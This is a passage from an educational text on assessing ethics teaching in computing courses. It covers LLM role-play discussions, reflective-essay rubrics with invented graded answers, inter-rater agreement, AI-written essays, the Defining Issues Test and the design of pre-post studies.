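| Contribution | 3.31 | 2.99 | 3.03 | 2.91 |
| Diversity of ideas | 3.06 | 2.28 | 2.34 | 2.39 |
| Influence | 3.18 | 2.78 | 2.74 | 2.71 |

Fellow students scored significantly higher than every model on all three measures, and the models did not differ significantly from one another. The gap was widest for diversity of ideas, even though the models were meant to provide different perspectives.

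In interviews, students complained that the models agreed with almost everything. The models tended to push back only against outrageous claims, such as that engineers needn't care about ethics. Students also wanted to hear the reasoning behind the models' ideas, but the researchers had capped messages at 150 characters after pilot users found long ones tiring, and this cap left little room for explanation. Newer models with longer messages and instructions to disagree might do better, but this study can't show that.

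The students were also less forgiving of the models. When the welfare model suggested putting an LED in the lens, one student thought the idea made no sense and trusted the model less. The student admitted that they would have excused a human welfare student and explained the problem. Role-play is partly meant to teach students to deal with people who know different things, and they may not practise this if they treat every mistake as a software fault.

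Students found the models easier to question. They directed 59 of their 74 questions (80%) to models, compared with the 60% expected if they had questioned everyone equally. They said they worried less about seeming confrontational. This was more comfortable for them, but they will have to disagree with human colleagues at work, and the system made it easy to avoid practising that.

Some of the exchanges were still useful. One student listed a "data manager" as a stakeholder, and a model prompted him to explain what he meant. He had not given it much thought, but he explained that such a person could misuse their access to invade users' privacy. Another student said the welfare model's replies mentioned marginalised people so often that the student began to wonder whether their solutions would satisfy it.

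The moderator was better received than the other models. It put speakers in a random order and kept time, so no loud student could take over, and it posted summaries that helped students who had lost track. However, nobody could interrupt to pursue a good point, and some students found the discussion broad but shallow.

It is unclear how much work the system would save a teacher. A trained facilitator was available at every session in case something went wrong, and someone still has to write the scenario and check the models' output. But one person could perhaps supervise several groups at once, whereas for its card version IoF2020 advises having a game leader who knows the rules. A teacher who wants to try this could start with only the moderator and leave the arguing to the students.

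## Reflective essays and how they are graded

At the end of the triage exercise, each student writes a short reflection on which decision they would now change and why. This is a *reflective essay*, a graded text in which a learner explains and examines their own reasoning about a case. Teachers set these essays because team designs and debates with assigned sides reveal little about how any one student thinks. But the essays are hard to grade fairly, and a language model can now write a decent one in seconds.

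### Reflection, summary and opinion

Reflection explains how the writer reached a conclusion and what they took for granted in doing so, whereas a summary reports what the class did and an opinion states the conclusion. Kember, McKay and colleagues (2008) sort written work into four levels in *A four-category scheme for coding and assessing the level of reflection*. The descriptions below follow York University's *Four Levels of Reflection* (2015), a teaching handout based on their scale, and the examples are invented.

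| Level | What the writer does | Example from the triage exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual action | Follows the steps with little thought | "We chose a target, picked the data and set a threshold." |
| Understanding | Grasps the concepts but adds nothing new | "A lower threshold finds more urgent patients but raises more false alarms." |
| Reflection | Connects the concepts to experience and draws a further conclusion | "I once waited five hours with a broken wrist, so I'd count longer waits as a harm too." |
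| Critical reflection | Questions a belief they held, then changes it or justifies keeping it | "I assumed that a false alarm harmed nobody. I now think it harms whoever is next in the queue." |

Only the top two levels count as reflection. The scale has no separate level for opinion, but a student who states a confident opinion without explaining how they came to it would presumably belong in the lower half, even if the teacher agrees.

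Faculty Focus' *Four Levels of Student Reflection* advises teachers not to expect critical reflection early or often, since even professionals don't change their beliefs every week.

Students rarely get that far. Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026), in *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, analysed 2,988 short essays that 283 first-year humanities students in Estonia wrote for a course on digital skills and AI. On a similar four-level scale, 94% of the essays were descriptive, meaning that students linked the material to their own experience but rarely considered another perspective. About 5% considered another perspective, and fewer than 1% reached the top level. A language model classified the essays, so these figures are approximate. The grading may partly explain the results, because depth was not a separate criterion and 70% of the submissions got full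 marks.

What students write also depends on what the teacher asks. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (Minish, Galster and Gilson, 2026) studied 1,518 answers that 91 third-year students in New Zealand wrote during a 2024 project course. Every week, students said what they had done well, what they had done less well and what they would do differently. They described what they should have done in 36% of their answers about what had gone less well, but in fewer than 1% of their answers about what had gone well. None of the questions was about other people, and students considered someone else's perspective in only a fifth of their answers. A teacher who wants students to discuss stakeholders should explicitly ask them to.

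### Two answers to the same prompt

The prompt returns to the triage agent's two settings, designs A and B. Design A misses 10 of 50 urgent patients. Design B misses only 2, both of whom have limited English, but raises 190 more false alarms. The prompt reads, "Your team chose B. Would you still choose it, and how has your reasoning changed, if at all?"

The rubric, also invented, keeps two criteria from the debate scheme, evidence and revision of view, and adds three others. Each is worth up to two points.

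| Criterion | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders | Names nobody in particular | Names at least two affected groups | Also explains where their interests conflict and who fares worst |
| Position | Makes no clear recommendation | Makes a clear recommendation | Also says what would change it |
| Counterargument | Gives none, or only a vague worry | States a specific objection | Also answers it |
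| Evidence | Gives none, or gets it wrong | Uses a relevant fact | Also says what the evidence can't settle |
| Revision of view | Doesn't compare earlier and present views | Says what changed, or that nothing did | Also explains why |

Here is a weak answer, graded line by line.

| Weak answer (invented) | Grader's comment |
|---|---|
| 1. "AI triage is an important issue that affects patients, nurses and hospitals." | Stakeholders: 1. It names three groups but no conflict between them. |
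| 2. "Our team chose design B, which found 48 of the 50 urgent patients." | Evidence: 1. The figure is correct and relevant. |
| 3. "Some people may have concerns about bias, so fairness matters too." | Counterargument: 0. Who might B treat unfairly, and how? |
| 4. "I would still choose B because patient safety should always come first." | Position: 1. It is clear, but a supporter of A could give the same reason. |
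| 5. "This exercise really opened my eyes to the importance of ethics in AI." | Revision of view: 0. It claims a change without saying what changed. |

The total is 3 out of 10. The strong answer reaches the same recommendation.

| Strong answer (invented) | Grader's comment |
|---|---|
| 1. "I would still choose B, because it misses 2 urgent patients and A misses 10." | Position and evidence: 1 each so far. |
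| 2. "When we set the threshold, I assumed that a false alarm harmed nobody." | Revision of view: 1 so far. It identifies an earlier belief that the writer no longer holds. |
| 3. "But B raises 190 more of them, and at five minutes each they take almost 16 hours of nurses' time away from people who are already waiting." | Revision of view: 2, for the reason. Stakeholders: 1, for the conflict between urgent patients and those in the queue. |
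| 4. "The best case for A is that only one in seven of B's alarms is real, so nurses may stop answering them." | Counterargument: 1 so far. |
| 5. "I don't think this defeats B, because a nurse can double-check a doubtful alarm but not one that the agent never raised." | Counterargument: 2, for the reply. |
| 6. "We have no figures on how often nurses ignore alarms, and I would switch to A if a trial showed that B's were going unanswered." | Evidence: 2, for the gap in the figures. Position: 2, for the condition. |

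This answer gets 9 out of 10. It loses a point because it doesn't mention that both patients B misses have limited English. It would count as critical reflection on Kember's scale, since the writer questions an assumption and then justifies keeping the original position. The writer does this without using the words "ethics", "fairness" or "safety", all of which appear in the weak answer.

Real students tend to have trouble with the same criteria. In *Can Our Students Recognize and Resolve Ethical Dilemmas?*, Shuman, Sindelar and colleagues (2004) had 120 students, from first-years to graduates, analyse three engineering cases in writing. A trained grader scored the analyses from 1 to 5 on five components. Students did best at recognising the dilemma (average 2.73) and worst at considering several perspectives (2.27) and reaching a justified resolution (2.15). They typically saw the obvious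 problem, looked at it from one side, then cited a rule or listed some options.

### Leaving the conclusion free

A student who wants a good mark can work out what the teacher believes and write that. This problem may be worse with reflective essays than with ordinary arguments, because the student is also tempted to tell a moving personal story about coming to share the teacher's opinion.

The usual reply is that teachers can use a rubric that rewards good reasoning, whatever conclusion students reach. Dougherty makes the same reply to teachers worried about politics. Shuman and colleagues likewise hold that teachers should evaluate students' "knowledge and capabilities, not values and beliefs". The encyclopedia entry *Ethics Assessment Rubrics* includes a criterion of this kind, which requires a well-reasoned argument for a clear conclusion and a critical look at the alternatives. A student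 who switched to design A could also earn 9 out of 10 under the triage rubric.

Rubrics can favour certain conclusions without anyone intending it. In the rubric that Shuman and colleagues used, the ideal resolution is a creative middle ground in which everybody wins. A student who argues that one party is simply right, or that nobody should build the system, would struggle to reach the top level even with an excellent argument. Teachers can check for this by writing two model answers with opposite conclusions and seeing whether both can get full marks. Showing both to the class beforehand would also help students believe that their grades don't depend on which conclusion they reach.

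None of this guarantees sincerity, since a student can defend design B very well and not care what happens to the patients. That is acceptable if the mark is meant to measure ethical judgement, but teachers shouldn't treat the mark as a measure of motivation, the third of Rest's components. A chapter from National Academies Press' *Instructional Assessment in the Classroom* advises against assessing ethical commitment in class. The best available tool is a survey about the conduct of students or the people around them, and there is no evidence that such surveys reveal much about what people do.

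### Do two graders agree?

A rubric should keep an essay's mark from depending heavily on who grades it. If two graders read the same 100 essays and decide whether each one answers a counterargument, they should mostly agree.

| | Second grader: yes | Second grader: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader: yes | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| First grader: no | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 70 essays, but each says yes 65% of the time, so they would often agree even without reading the essays. By chance, both would say yes on 0.65 × 0.65 = 42.25% of essays and both would say no on 0.35 × 0.35 = 12.25%, for a total of 54.5%.

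Cohen's kappa, a simpler version of the measure that Nedos and colleagues used on triage models, shows how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the graders achieved:

kappa = (0.70 − 0.545) ÷ (1 − 0.545) = 0.155 ÷ 0.455 ≈ 0.34

By a common convention, 0.34 is only "fair". For 30 of the 100 students, the point depends on which grader they happen to get.

Kappa can also be very low when nearly every essay passes, even if the graders usually agree. If two graders each pass 96 of 100 essays, and 92 of those are the same essays, their agreement is 92% but kappa is slightly below zero. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that AI models judging whether research plans were free of ethical problems agreed more than 90% of the time, but kappa was below 0.25 because almost all the plans were fine. Teachers should therefore report both percentage agreement and kappa.

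Published figures for how closely raters agree on ethics work vary a lot. In *The Effect of Value-Focused Discussions on Scientists' Ethical Decision Making* (2024), three researchers coded scientists' responses to ethical dilemmas. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.53 for the values that the scientists mentioned and 0.39 for their type of moral reasoning. Shuman and colleagues report consistency between two raters of 0.74 to 0.90, depending on the case. They used Cronbach's alpha, which can be high even if one rater is always harsher than the other, so these figures are not comparable with kappa.

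In *The Engineering Professional Skills Assessment 2.0* (Ater Kranov, Schmeckpeper and Beyerlein, 2025), engineering faculty scored transcripts of student discussions. On the ethics criterion, 82.9% of their scores were identical. After they discussed their disagreements, 88.4% were identical on a new set of transcripts. The paper gives only these percentages, which are not corrected for chance agreement.

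Graders also show low agreement outside ethics. Two lecturers who graded 50 engineering essays reached a kappa of 0.63 in *An LLM-Powered Assessment Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) For Higher Education* (2026). An instructor and a teaching assistant who graded design-thinking coursework reached only 0.09 in *Human or AI?* (2025).

Clearer guidelines can help graders agree. When Minish and colleagues first had three people check answers for signs that the student had considered someone else's perspective, agreement was 0.33 on a measure similar to kappa. The three discussed their disagreements, rewrote the guidelines and reached 0.68 on the next 100 answers. But *Determining the level of reflective thinking* (1999), an earlier test of a reflection scale, found that judges disagreed about the significance of what students had written, and that vague guidelines were not the cause. Clearer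 guidelines can settle whether "some people may have concerns about bias" counts as a counterargument, but probably not whether an insight is deep. This is a good reason to grade concrete features, as the triage rubric does, and to use Kember's levels mainly for feedback.

### Three years of ethics essays in a computing course

In *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing*, Shakil, Denny and colleagues (2027) studied essay assignments in a compulsory first-year course on computer systems. The course had 570 students in 2024, 409 in 2025 and 425 in 2026. Each student wrote two essays of 400 to 500 words on topics such as digital addiction or AI in hiring. Together the essays were worth 8% of the final grade, and they were the course's only assessment of ethics.

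In 2024 and 2025, teaching assistants marked the essays out of 7, with one point each for clarity, organisation, evidence, ethical reasoning, referencing, disclosure of AI use and length, so length counted as much as ethical reasoning. The 2026 rubric had 16 points, 8 of them for the essay itself, which now needed a clear position, at least two stakeholders and a counterargument. A separate reflection and the references were worth 4 points each.

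Students could use generative AI in all three years, provided that they disclosed it. In 2026 the teachers also gave them a procedure:

1. Write a complete draft without AI, and confirm on a checklist that it includes two stakeholders and a counterargument and flags any claims that need evidence.
2. Ask an AI tool to refine the draft, but not to rewrite it.
3. Accept suggestions that make the text clearer, and reject any that change the argument.
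4. Make the final edits, then hand in the draft, the essay, the references and a reflection of 100 to 200 words on how AI was used and what changed. A disclosure form goes in separately.

The draft earned no marks, but a student who left it out got zero. Students who didn't use AI had to submit one too.

When AI was optional, about two-thirds of students used it, with no significant change from 2024 to 2025. Under the 2026 procedure, 93% used it. Most said they used it for grammar and style. Among those who used AI on the first essay, the share who brainstormed with it fell from 47% in 2025 to 15% in 2026, as one would hope if students had to write a draft first.

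Shakil and colleagues found no significant difference in second-essay scores between students who used AI and those who didn't in either 2025 or 2026, after adjusting for first-essay scores. In 2026, AI users averaged 14.83 out of 16 and the others 14.50. A difference would have been hard to detect because scores were so close to the maximum and very few students had avoided AI. Because the rubric changed, the scores can't be compared to tell whether the essays improved from one year to the next.

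Some of the evidence about how students worked is encouraging. In 2026, more than 80% of students who used AI said they had rejected or changed some of its suggestions, most often to protect their own ideas. One wrote, "My opinion is much better than AI's." Markers compared the drafts with the final essays and saw critical engagement with AI in 81% of first submissions and 77% of second ones. They judged that the student's reasoning had developed, beyond surface edits, in 85% and 81% respectively. But Shakil and colleagues did not test whether different markers would make the same judgements, and they had no group that wrote the 2026 essays without the procedure.

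The checklist also relies on students being honest. They confirm that the draft is in their own words, but a student could have a model write the draft, a slightly better final version and a thoughtful reflection on the differences.

### When a model can write the essay

Essay grading assumes that the quality of a text reflects the ability of the person who handed it in, as *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) makes explicit. *A Review of Generative AI in Computer Science Education* (2025) recommended reflective essays and oral presentations to ensure that students show personal understanding. Oral presentations now serve that purpose better than essays do.

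Karjus and colleagues ran their Estonian essays through a program that detects AI-written text. It labelled 8.5% of essays from the first week as likely generated, and 40.3% from the thirteenth. The course allowed AI for feedback and never expressly banned it for writing, although the teachers encouraged students to write unaided. More worryingly, the program labelled 51% of the few essays that showed deeper reflection as likely generated. Language models fluently produce text that expresses doubt, considers another point of view or describes a change of mind, and these are the same features that earn marks on a reflection rubric.

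These are estimates for the whole class, and teachers shouldn't use such programs to accuse individual students. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) cites tests in which detectors were unreliable and often misclassified the writing of non-native English speakers. The Estonian team's detector doesn't officially support Estonian. It correctly sorted 25 human texts and 25 generated ones, but when a model lightly edited the human texts, it flagged only one of the 25. Even so, detector errors alone would not easily explain a nearly fivefold rise over one semester.

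A good essay written at home is therefore weak evidence that its author can reason about ethics. Take-home essays can still be worth setting, since students who do the work get practice and feedback, and the teacher can ask them about what they wrote. For a grade that carries more weight, a teacher could have students write the essay in class, or use one of the alternatives below.

### Oral defence, design logs and projects

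In an oral defence, the teacher asks the student to explain the work and apply the reasoning to a changed case. The teacher might ask the student who wrote the strong triage answer whether they would still choose B if the hospital had half as many nurses. Five minutes each for a class of 425 would take about 35 hours, or under four hours for each of the nine markers who graded the 2026 essays. A teacher with less help could question a random fifth of the class, without telling students in advance who will be chosen.

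Time for oral questions has to be planned. Shakiba (2026), in *When AI Can Build It, What Should We Assess?*, describes a postgraduate engineering course at the University of Sydney with 87 students in 17 teams. Each team gave an eight-minute demonstration followed by two minutes of questions. Every member was supposed to be able to answer for any part of the project, but usually only one got to speak. Shakiba now suggests about seven minutes of questions per team, and notes that assessors may also differ in how they judge oral answers.

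The same course used a design log, a dated record that students keep as they work. Students noted their use of AI alongside each saved change to their code, and had to cite specific entries in their individual reflections. For a triage project, a log might show that a team set its threshold before discussing false alarms, even if a student claimed otherwise in the final essay. This makes it harder to invent a neat account afterwards, and Shakiba warns that reflection written in hindsight can become a performance. But a student can also use AI to write the log, the reflection and the prepared explanation, so these may not be independent pieces of evidence. The course therefore kept a supervised exam worth 30% of the grade.

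Projects are a third option. The course on ethics in language technology that Nissim and colleagues started at Groningen, and later taught at Pavia and Turin in Italy, has no conventional final exam or essay because they thought neither would best help students consolidate what they had learned. In the first year, Groningen students interviewed senior researchers, most of them members of their field's ethics committee. In the next two years, students taught high-school classes about language technology. The Italian courses were too short for school visits, so students gave their presentations to one another. In 2024/2025, groups could make anything that would explain the issues to an audience of their choice. A group in Turin wrote a leaflet for people in care homes, warning them that software can now imitate a person's voice convincingly, and a group in Pavia made one for primary-school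 children.

Students find it harder to rely on phrases they don't understand when they present to an audience, especially one that can ask questions. Nissim and colleagues attended all the school presentations in Groningen and so heard the students' answers. However, their published criteria for the presentations cover accuracy, clarity, choice of topics, storytelling and interaction with the pupils, but not the quality of the students' own ethical reasoning. A group could therefore do very well by explaining other people's arguments clearly.

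The course still includes some essay writing, since the individual reflections for the school project could run to 700 words. The instructions include the good advice that students who mention meeting and solving several problems should say what the problems were. Nissim and colleagues judge the course a great success, based on what students produced and said about it. They had no comparison group, and many of the comments they quote come from these reflections, which students knew their teachers would assess.

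## How researchers measure a change in ethical judgement

A graded essay shows how well a student reasoned on one occasion. To find out whether teaching changed anything, researchers usually run a *pre-post study*, in which the same people take the same measure before and after the teaching. The choice of measure strongly affects what researchers can learn, because most measures assess only one of Rest's four components and some assess none.

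| Instrument | What people do | Component it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Defining Issues Test (DIT) | Rate and rank considerations in general moral dilemmas | Judgement |
| ESIT and EERI | Rate considerations in engineering dilemmas | Judgement |
| EASE | Rate their own interest and confidence | None directly |
| EPRA | Rate statements about social responsibility | Closest to motivation |
| TESSE | Rate statements about short cases | Sensitivity, with hints |
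| Think-aloud tasks | Do technical work and describe their thoughts | Sensitivity |

None of these measures shows whether someone would act on a decision, because that requires evidence of conduct. Abdalla and colleagues point out that most evaluations use students' self-reported interest in ethics as a proxy for whether they will use what they learned.

### The Defining Issues Test

Rest first published the DIT in 1974. It builds on the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who interviewed people about moral dilemmas and sorted their reasoning into stages, but replaces the interview with multiple choice. *DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) describes the five dilemmas in the second version, DIT-2. In one, a father considers stealing food for his starving family from a rich man who is hoarding it. After each dilemma, the person rates the importance of twelve short considerations,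 then ranks the top four.

The considerations represent three ways of thinking. Some concern personal interest, meaning what the father or people close to him stand to gain or lose. Others concern maintaining norms, such as obeying the law. The third kind, which researchers call postconventional or principled, concerns whether the laws and institutions are themselves fair.

*Alchemy and Beyond* (Rest, Thoma and colleagues, 1997) explains the main score, called P. A principled consideration earns 4 points if the person ranks it first, 3 if second, 2 if third and 1 if fourth. The four ranks are therefore worth 10 points in total for each dilemma, and 50 across all five.

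| Dilemma | Ranks given to principled items | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Famine | 1st and 3rd | 6 |
| Reporter | 2nd | 3 |
| School board | 1st and 4th | 5 |
| Cancer | 1st | 4 |
| Demonstration | 3rd | 2 |
| Total | | 20 of 50 |

Twenty points out of 50 gives a P score of 40, which means that principled considerations received 40% of the weight in the person's rankings. The score is not the percentage of dilemmas the person got right, and whether they think the father should steal the food does not affect it.

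P does not reflect how people rate the less sophisticated considerations, so Rest's team developed a second score, N2. To calculate it, they start with almost the same points as P. They then subtract the person's average rating of the personal-interest items from their average rating of the principled items, divide the difference by the spread of those ratings, multiply by three and add the result. Two students with a P of 40 will get different N2 scores if only one of them rates the personal-interest items low. In four studies of ethics teaching with 502 participants, N2 showed the change between the two tests more clearly than P did.

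Kohlberg thought interviews were the best way to see how people reason. Rest and colleagues disagree because they doubt that people can observe how they reach a moral judgement. They note that Kohlberg's interviewees talked like the philosopher John Rawls, while those of the psychologist Carol Gilligan talked like feminists. If Rest and colleagues are right, reflective essays have the same problem. The Defining Issues Test (DIT) instead gives people a list of considerations, but they may recognise a good reason that they would never have thought of alone, so the DIT can't measure sensitivity.

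Critics can also object that the test treats one kind of moral thinking as more advanced than another. DIT scores typically correlate at 0.40 to 0.60 with political attitudes. Rest and colleagues reply that the scores predict people's views on public issues even after researchers account for how liberal or conservative those people are. That shows the test measures something besides politics, though it doesn't settle whether principled thinking is better.

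The test includes meaningless items to catch people who try to fake a good score by choosing whatever sounds impressive. According to *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work*, a score above 8 on these items may be grounds for excluding someone.

DIT-2 takes 30 to 45 minutes to complete, according to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, so testing students before and after a module can take as long as the module itself. Only the center can score DIT-2, and its standard fee is $5.50 per person.

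### Tests written for engineers

None of the DIT's dilemmas involves technical work. *Assessment Instruments for Engineering Ethics Education* (Kim and Bairaktarova, 2023) reviewed eight instruments developed or adapted for engineering students. The Engineering and Science Issues Test (ESIT, 2010) keeps the DIT's scoring but uses dilemmas from science and engineering. The Engineering Ethical Reasoning Instrument (EERI, 2014) takes its scenarios from students' own design projects. Students choose what they would do, then rate how much each consideration mattered.

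A test with familiar scenarios may still fail to detect learning. *The Challenges of Assessing In-the-Moment Ethical Decision-Making* (2024) recounts that earlier researchers used the EERI in a one-semester course with substantial ethics content and found no significant growth. That result alone doesn't show whether the students' reasoning had not improved or the test was not sensitive enough to detect it. Students who took the ESIT on paper also improved more than those who took it online, so switching formats halfway through a study could create an apparent change or hide a real one.

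Another instrument in the review, by Pinkus and colleagues, scores written analyses of bioengineering cases. One of its measures counts how often students label, define or apply a moral concept, and reports the share of cases in which they apply it. A student who writes that "fairness matters too" has labelled a concept without defining or applying it. Scoring written analyses takes more work than scoring a questionnaire, but it measures reasoning that students produce themselves.

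### Asking students to rate themselves

Horton and colleagues created the Ethics Attitudes and Self-Efficacy survey (EASE) for their 2022 study at the University of Toronto. Its six questions cover interest in ethical issues in technology and confidence with them, and the maximum total score is 42, according to *Notes on 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses'*. The Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations* describes this as confidence in identifying, raising and discussing such issues.

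EASE is quick, uses no trolley problems and is easy to repeat every term. Students' answers are also consistent across its questions, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 before the teaching and 0.90 after. But a high alpha doesn't show that the ratings are accurate, because a student who overestimates their ability on all six questions is also answering consistently. The interest questions come closer to measuring what Rest calls motivation, but they never require students to weigh the right action against a bonus or a deadline.

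The Engineering Professional Responsibility Assessment (EPRA) covers attitudes in more depth, with 50 statements on topics such as social awareness and the benefits and drawbacks of acting on it. It also relies on students' self-reports.

### Noticing an issue without a prompt

Ethical sensitivity is awkward to test, because asking someone about the ethical issue in a case tells them that there is one. In *Test of Ethical Sensitivity in Science and Engineering (TESSE)*, Borenstein, Drake and colleagues describe an instrument they developed in 2008 after running into problems with DIT-2. Students read seven short cases and say how far they agree with a series of statements about each. The format is practical for large classes, but a statement about consent, for example, could alert a student who hadn't thought of it.

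Open questions, which don't supply a list of answers, give students fewer clues about what the researcher is looking for. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, describes two studies that used them. Ritter (2006) asked management students how they would act in a short case and then had them list five issues they had considered. In Finland, Myyry and Helkama (2002) gave students a 500-word story about child abuse and asked which elements should count in deciding on foster care. Still, a student who receives a story like that during an ethics course can guess what the researcher is looking for.

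It is better to hide the ethical issue in ordinary work. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, had machine-learning engineers think aloud as they worked with unfamiliar training data for facial recognition. Some had a datasheet, a document explaining where a dataset came from and what it is suitable for. Boyd compared how early and how often engineers with and without one noticed ethical issues. The task is much closer to what a practitioner has to do, but the method is slow, and thinking aloud may change how people work. Boyd also defines sensitivity broadly, to include working out the details of a problem and deciding what to do about it, so the full measure overlaps with what Rest calls judgement.

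### How a gain can mislead

Even a good instrument can lead to a wrong conclusion if the study is badly designed. Suppose 60 students take a test like the DIT before and after an ethics module, and their average rises by 5 points. The module may not have caused the rise. To check, researchers need before-and-after scores from similar students who did not take the module, such as those in another section of the same course.

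| Invented example | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with the module | 36 | 41 | 5 |
| Comparison group | 35 | 40 | 5 |
| Difference in gains | | | 0 |

The gain was real, but the module didn't cause it. Perhaps both groups followed the same scandal in the news, or learned something from another course. Students also change during university. In a dozen studies that Rest and colleagues cite, DIT scores rose by 0.80 standard deviations between the first and final years of college.

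A difference of zero also doesn't prove that the module had no effect. If scores have a standard deviation of 14 and the two tests correlate at 0.8, both plausible for the DIT, the margin of error is about 3 points in each direction. The module could have had an effect too small to detect with 120 students.

A comparison group also has to resemble the group being taught. In the 2022 Toronto study, the comparison students came from a different course, and 38% of them were women, compared with 24% of the students who took the modules. The two groups had similar EASE scores at the start, which makes the comparison more credible, but they may have differed in ways that nobody measured.

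Northeastern's study of its 2021 modules had no comparison group, but Kopec and colleagues included a check question. Before and after the module, students rated how sure they had been, before they enrolled, that they only wanted to major in computing or a related field. This question was about the past, so the answers should have stayed the same, but the average rose from 3.63 to 3.71 on a five-point scale. Agreement that designers should consider the moral implications of each choice rose by the same amount, from 4.57 to 4.65. Two of the study's four target attitudes moved significantly more than the check question.

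Another weakness of the statement about moral implications is that everyone knows the right answer. Students often want to please a researcher, especially one who has just taught them. Kopec and colleagues tried to test for this by asking whether the module had improved students' programming, which it hadn't. The average answer was 2.58, below the midpoint, which they took as a sign that students were not just being nice. This is some reassurance, but students who reject an implausible claim about the module could still agree with a plausible one to please the researcher.

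Scores near the top of the scale cause the opposite problem. Before the module, 64% of the students already strongly agreed with that statement, so their scores could not rise. Kopec and colleagues suggest a seven-point scale. A harder task would probably help more, since someone who strongly agrees on a five-point scale is likely to strongly agree on a seven-point one too.

Practice can also raise scores. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development reports little evidence of this for the DIT, especially when a semester separates the two tests. A case analysis is more vulnerable because students may discuss the case with friends between tests. A researcher can use two cases, giving each half of the students a different one first and then swapping them, so that neither practice with one case nor a difference in difficulty is mistaken for learning.

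Students who skip the second test can also distort the results. If 100 students average 60 on the first test and the weakest 20, who average 40, skip the second, the average rises to 65 without anyone changing. Comparing only students who took both tests avoids this problem. Kopec and colleagues did this, but had usable pairs of results from 189 of 431 students (44%). They excluded students for good reasons, such as rushing the survey or attending no sessions, but those who remained were probably more conscientious than the class as a whole and may have been easier to persuade.

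Self-ratings can also fall when students improve. A student who has never thought about training data might rate their ability to spot ethical problems at 6 out of 7. After a good module, they realise how much they used to miss and give themselves a 5, so the survey records a decline even though they now spot more. Researchers can instead ask at the end whether the module improved the student's ability, as Kopec and colleagues did with several questions, but this makes the hoped-for answer even more obvious.

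Schwitzgebel argues that several distortions in this literature, including researchers' hopes for their own curricula and the tendency to publish positive findings, make studies more likely to find an effect where there isn't one. Ceiling effects and stricter self-ratings make a real effect harder to detect. A reader therefore can't correct a weak study by subtracting a fixed amount from its result.

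### What a convincing study would contain

Random assignment makes differences between the groups a matter of chance, but it is rare even in medicine, where ethics teaching has been evaluated for longer. *Effectiveness of medical ethics education*, a review of 26 studies published from 1990 to 2017, found that 11 had a control group and only five described randomisation. Only one study combined tests before and after the teaching, a control group and a later follow-up.

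Teachers who feel it is unfair to deny some students the module can still run a randomised trial. Barchi, Kasimatis-Singleton and colleagues (2013), in *Building research capacity in Botswana*, report a 2010 trial in which everyone attended seminars on research ethics and was randomly assigned one of two forms of online training. A machine-learning course could also vary the timing, with a random half of the sections taking the module in week 4, the rest taking it in week 10, and everyone tested in week 8. Random assignment can't balance the groups well with only two sections, so a department would need to include many sections or run the trial over several terms.

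The test should be a technical task that doesn't mention ethics. Students might receive a hospital dataset and instructions to prepare it for a model that predicts missed appointments. If the records leave out most patients who needed an interpreter, the researcher can count how many students mention this in their notes. The problem should differ from the ones in the module, or the study will only show that students remember the module's examples.

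Graders shouldn't know which students took the module or when they did the work. In the Finnish study, the investigator scored the answers, and an investigator who expects improvement can easily see it. Names and dates are easy to remove, but clues in the writing are harder to remove because students fresh from a module may use terms such as "stakeholder analysis". The rubric should therefore give points for identifying who is harmed and how, whatever words the student uses. Two graders should score each answer independently.

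Researchers should publish their hypotheses and exclusion rules in advance, as Kopec and colleagues did, and try to test every student they assigned, including those who missed the session.

Researchers should test the students again months later, ideally through an ordinary assignment in another course with a different teacher. By then students will have forgotten some of the vocabulary, and they will have less reason to think anyone is checking their ethics.

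## What studies of students have found

Most studies find that students like ethics modules and feel more confident after them, and a few find small shifts in attitude. There is less evidence that students reason better. One study of a machine-learning course found somewhat deeper essays at the end of term, while an older controlled study of engineering students found no benefit on the Defining Issues Test. Most of these studies had no comparison group. Most also tested students only during the term they were taught, so they can't show how long any change lasted.

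### Whether students like the modules

Harvard surveyed students after the sessions in its 2017–18 pilot, asking how far they agreed with five statements. *Embedded EthiCS* lists the results for nine courses, one of which appears twice because it ran twice.

| Statement about the session | Share agreeing, lowest to highest | Introduction to AI |
|---|---|---|
| It was interesting | 80–100% | 80% |
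| It was relevant to me | 78–100% | 80% |
| It helped me think more clearly about the moral issues | 60–100% | 60% |
| It increased my interest in those issues | 72–100% | 80% |
| I'd be interested in learning more ethics in later computing courses | 73–100% | 100% |

Agreement varied most on the only statement about reasoning, that the session had helped students think more clearly. The nine courses do not include the machine-learning course. Harvard does not report how many students responded, and the figures for the introductory AI course are all multiples of 20%, so as few as five students may have answered. Nobody surveyed the students before the sessions, so the results show that students approved of the sessions but not that the sessions changed them. The Harvard team knew this and wanted to measure the effects over several years, including after graduation.

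*Embedded Ethics in CS* (Farghally, Seyam and Ellis, 2025) reports on three courses at Virginia Tech in spring 2024: a second-year course on data structures, a third-year course on algorithms and a final-year software project. In the first two, students wrote about ethical issues connected to the programming they were learning. Most found the assignments relevant and interesting, but only half in each course wanted similar assignments in their other computing courses.

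The last ethics assignment was the least popular. Only 44% of the data structures students and 43% of the algorithms students thought it had improved their ethical reasoning. Farghally and colleagues suggest this was because students were busy with final projects and exams. The topic may also have mattered, since both courses ended with an assignment about social media, and students may have felt they already knew the issues. Moving that assignment to the middle of the term would help separate the two explanations.

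Students in a graduate machine-learning course at the University of Colorado Boulder rated the helpfulness of its ethics activities at 2.41 out of 3. *Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula* (Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari, 2025) reports that a lecture on explaining models' decisions scored highest (2.47) and ethics questions in the homework scored lowest (2.30), though the differences were not statistically significant. The scale ran from "neutral" to "strongly helped", so students could not give a negative rating.

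### Small shifts in attitude

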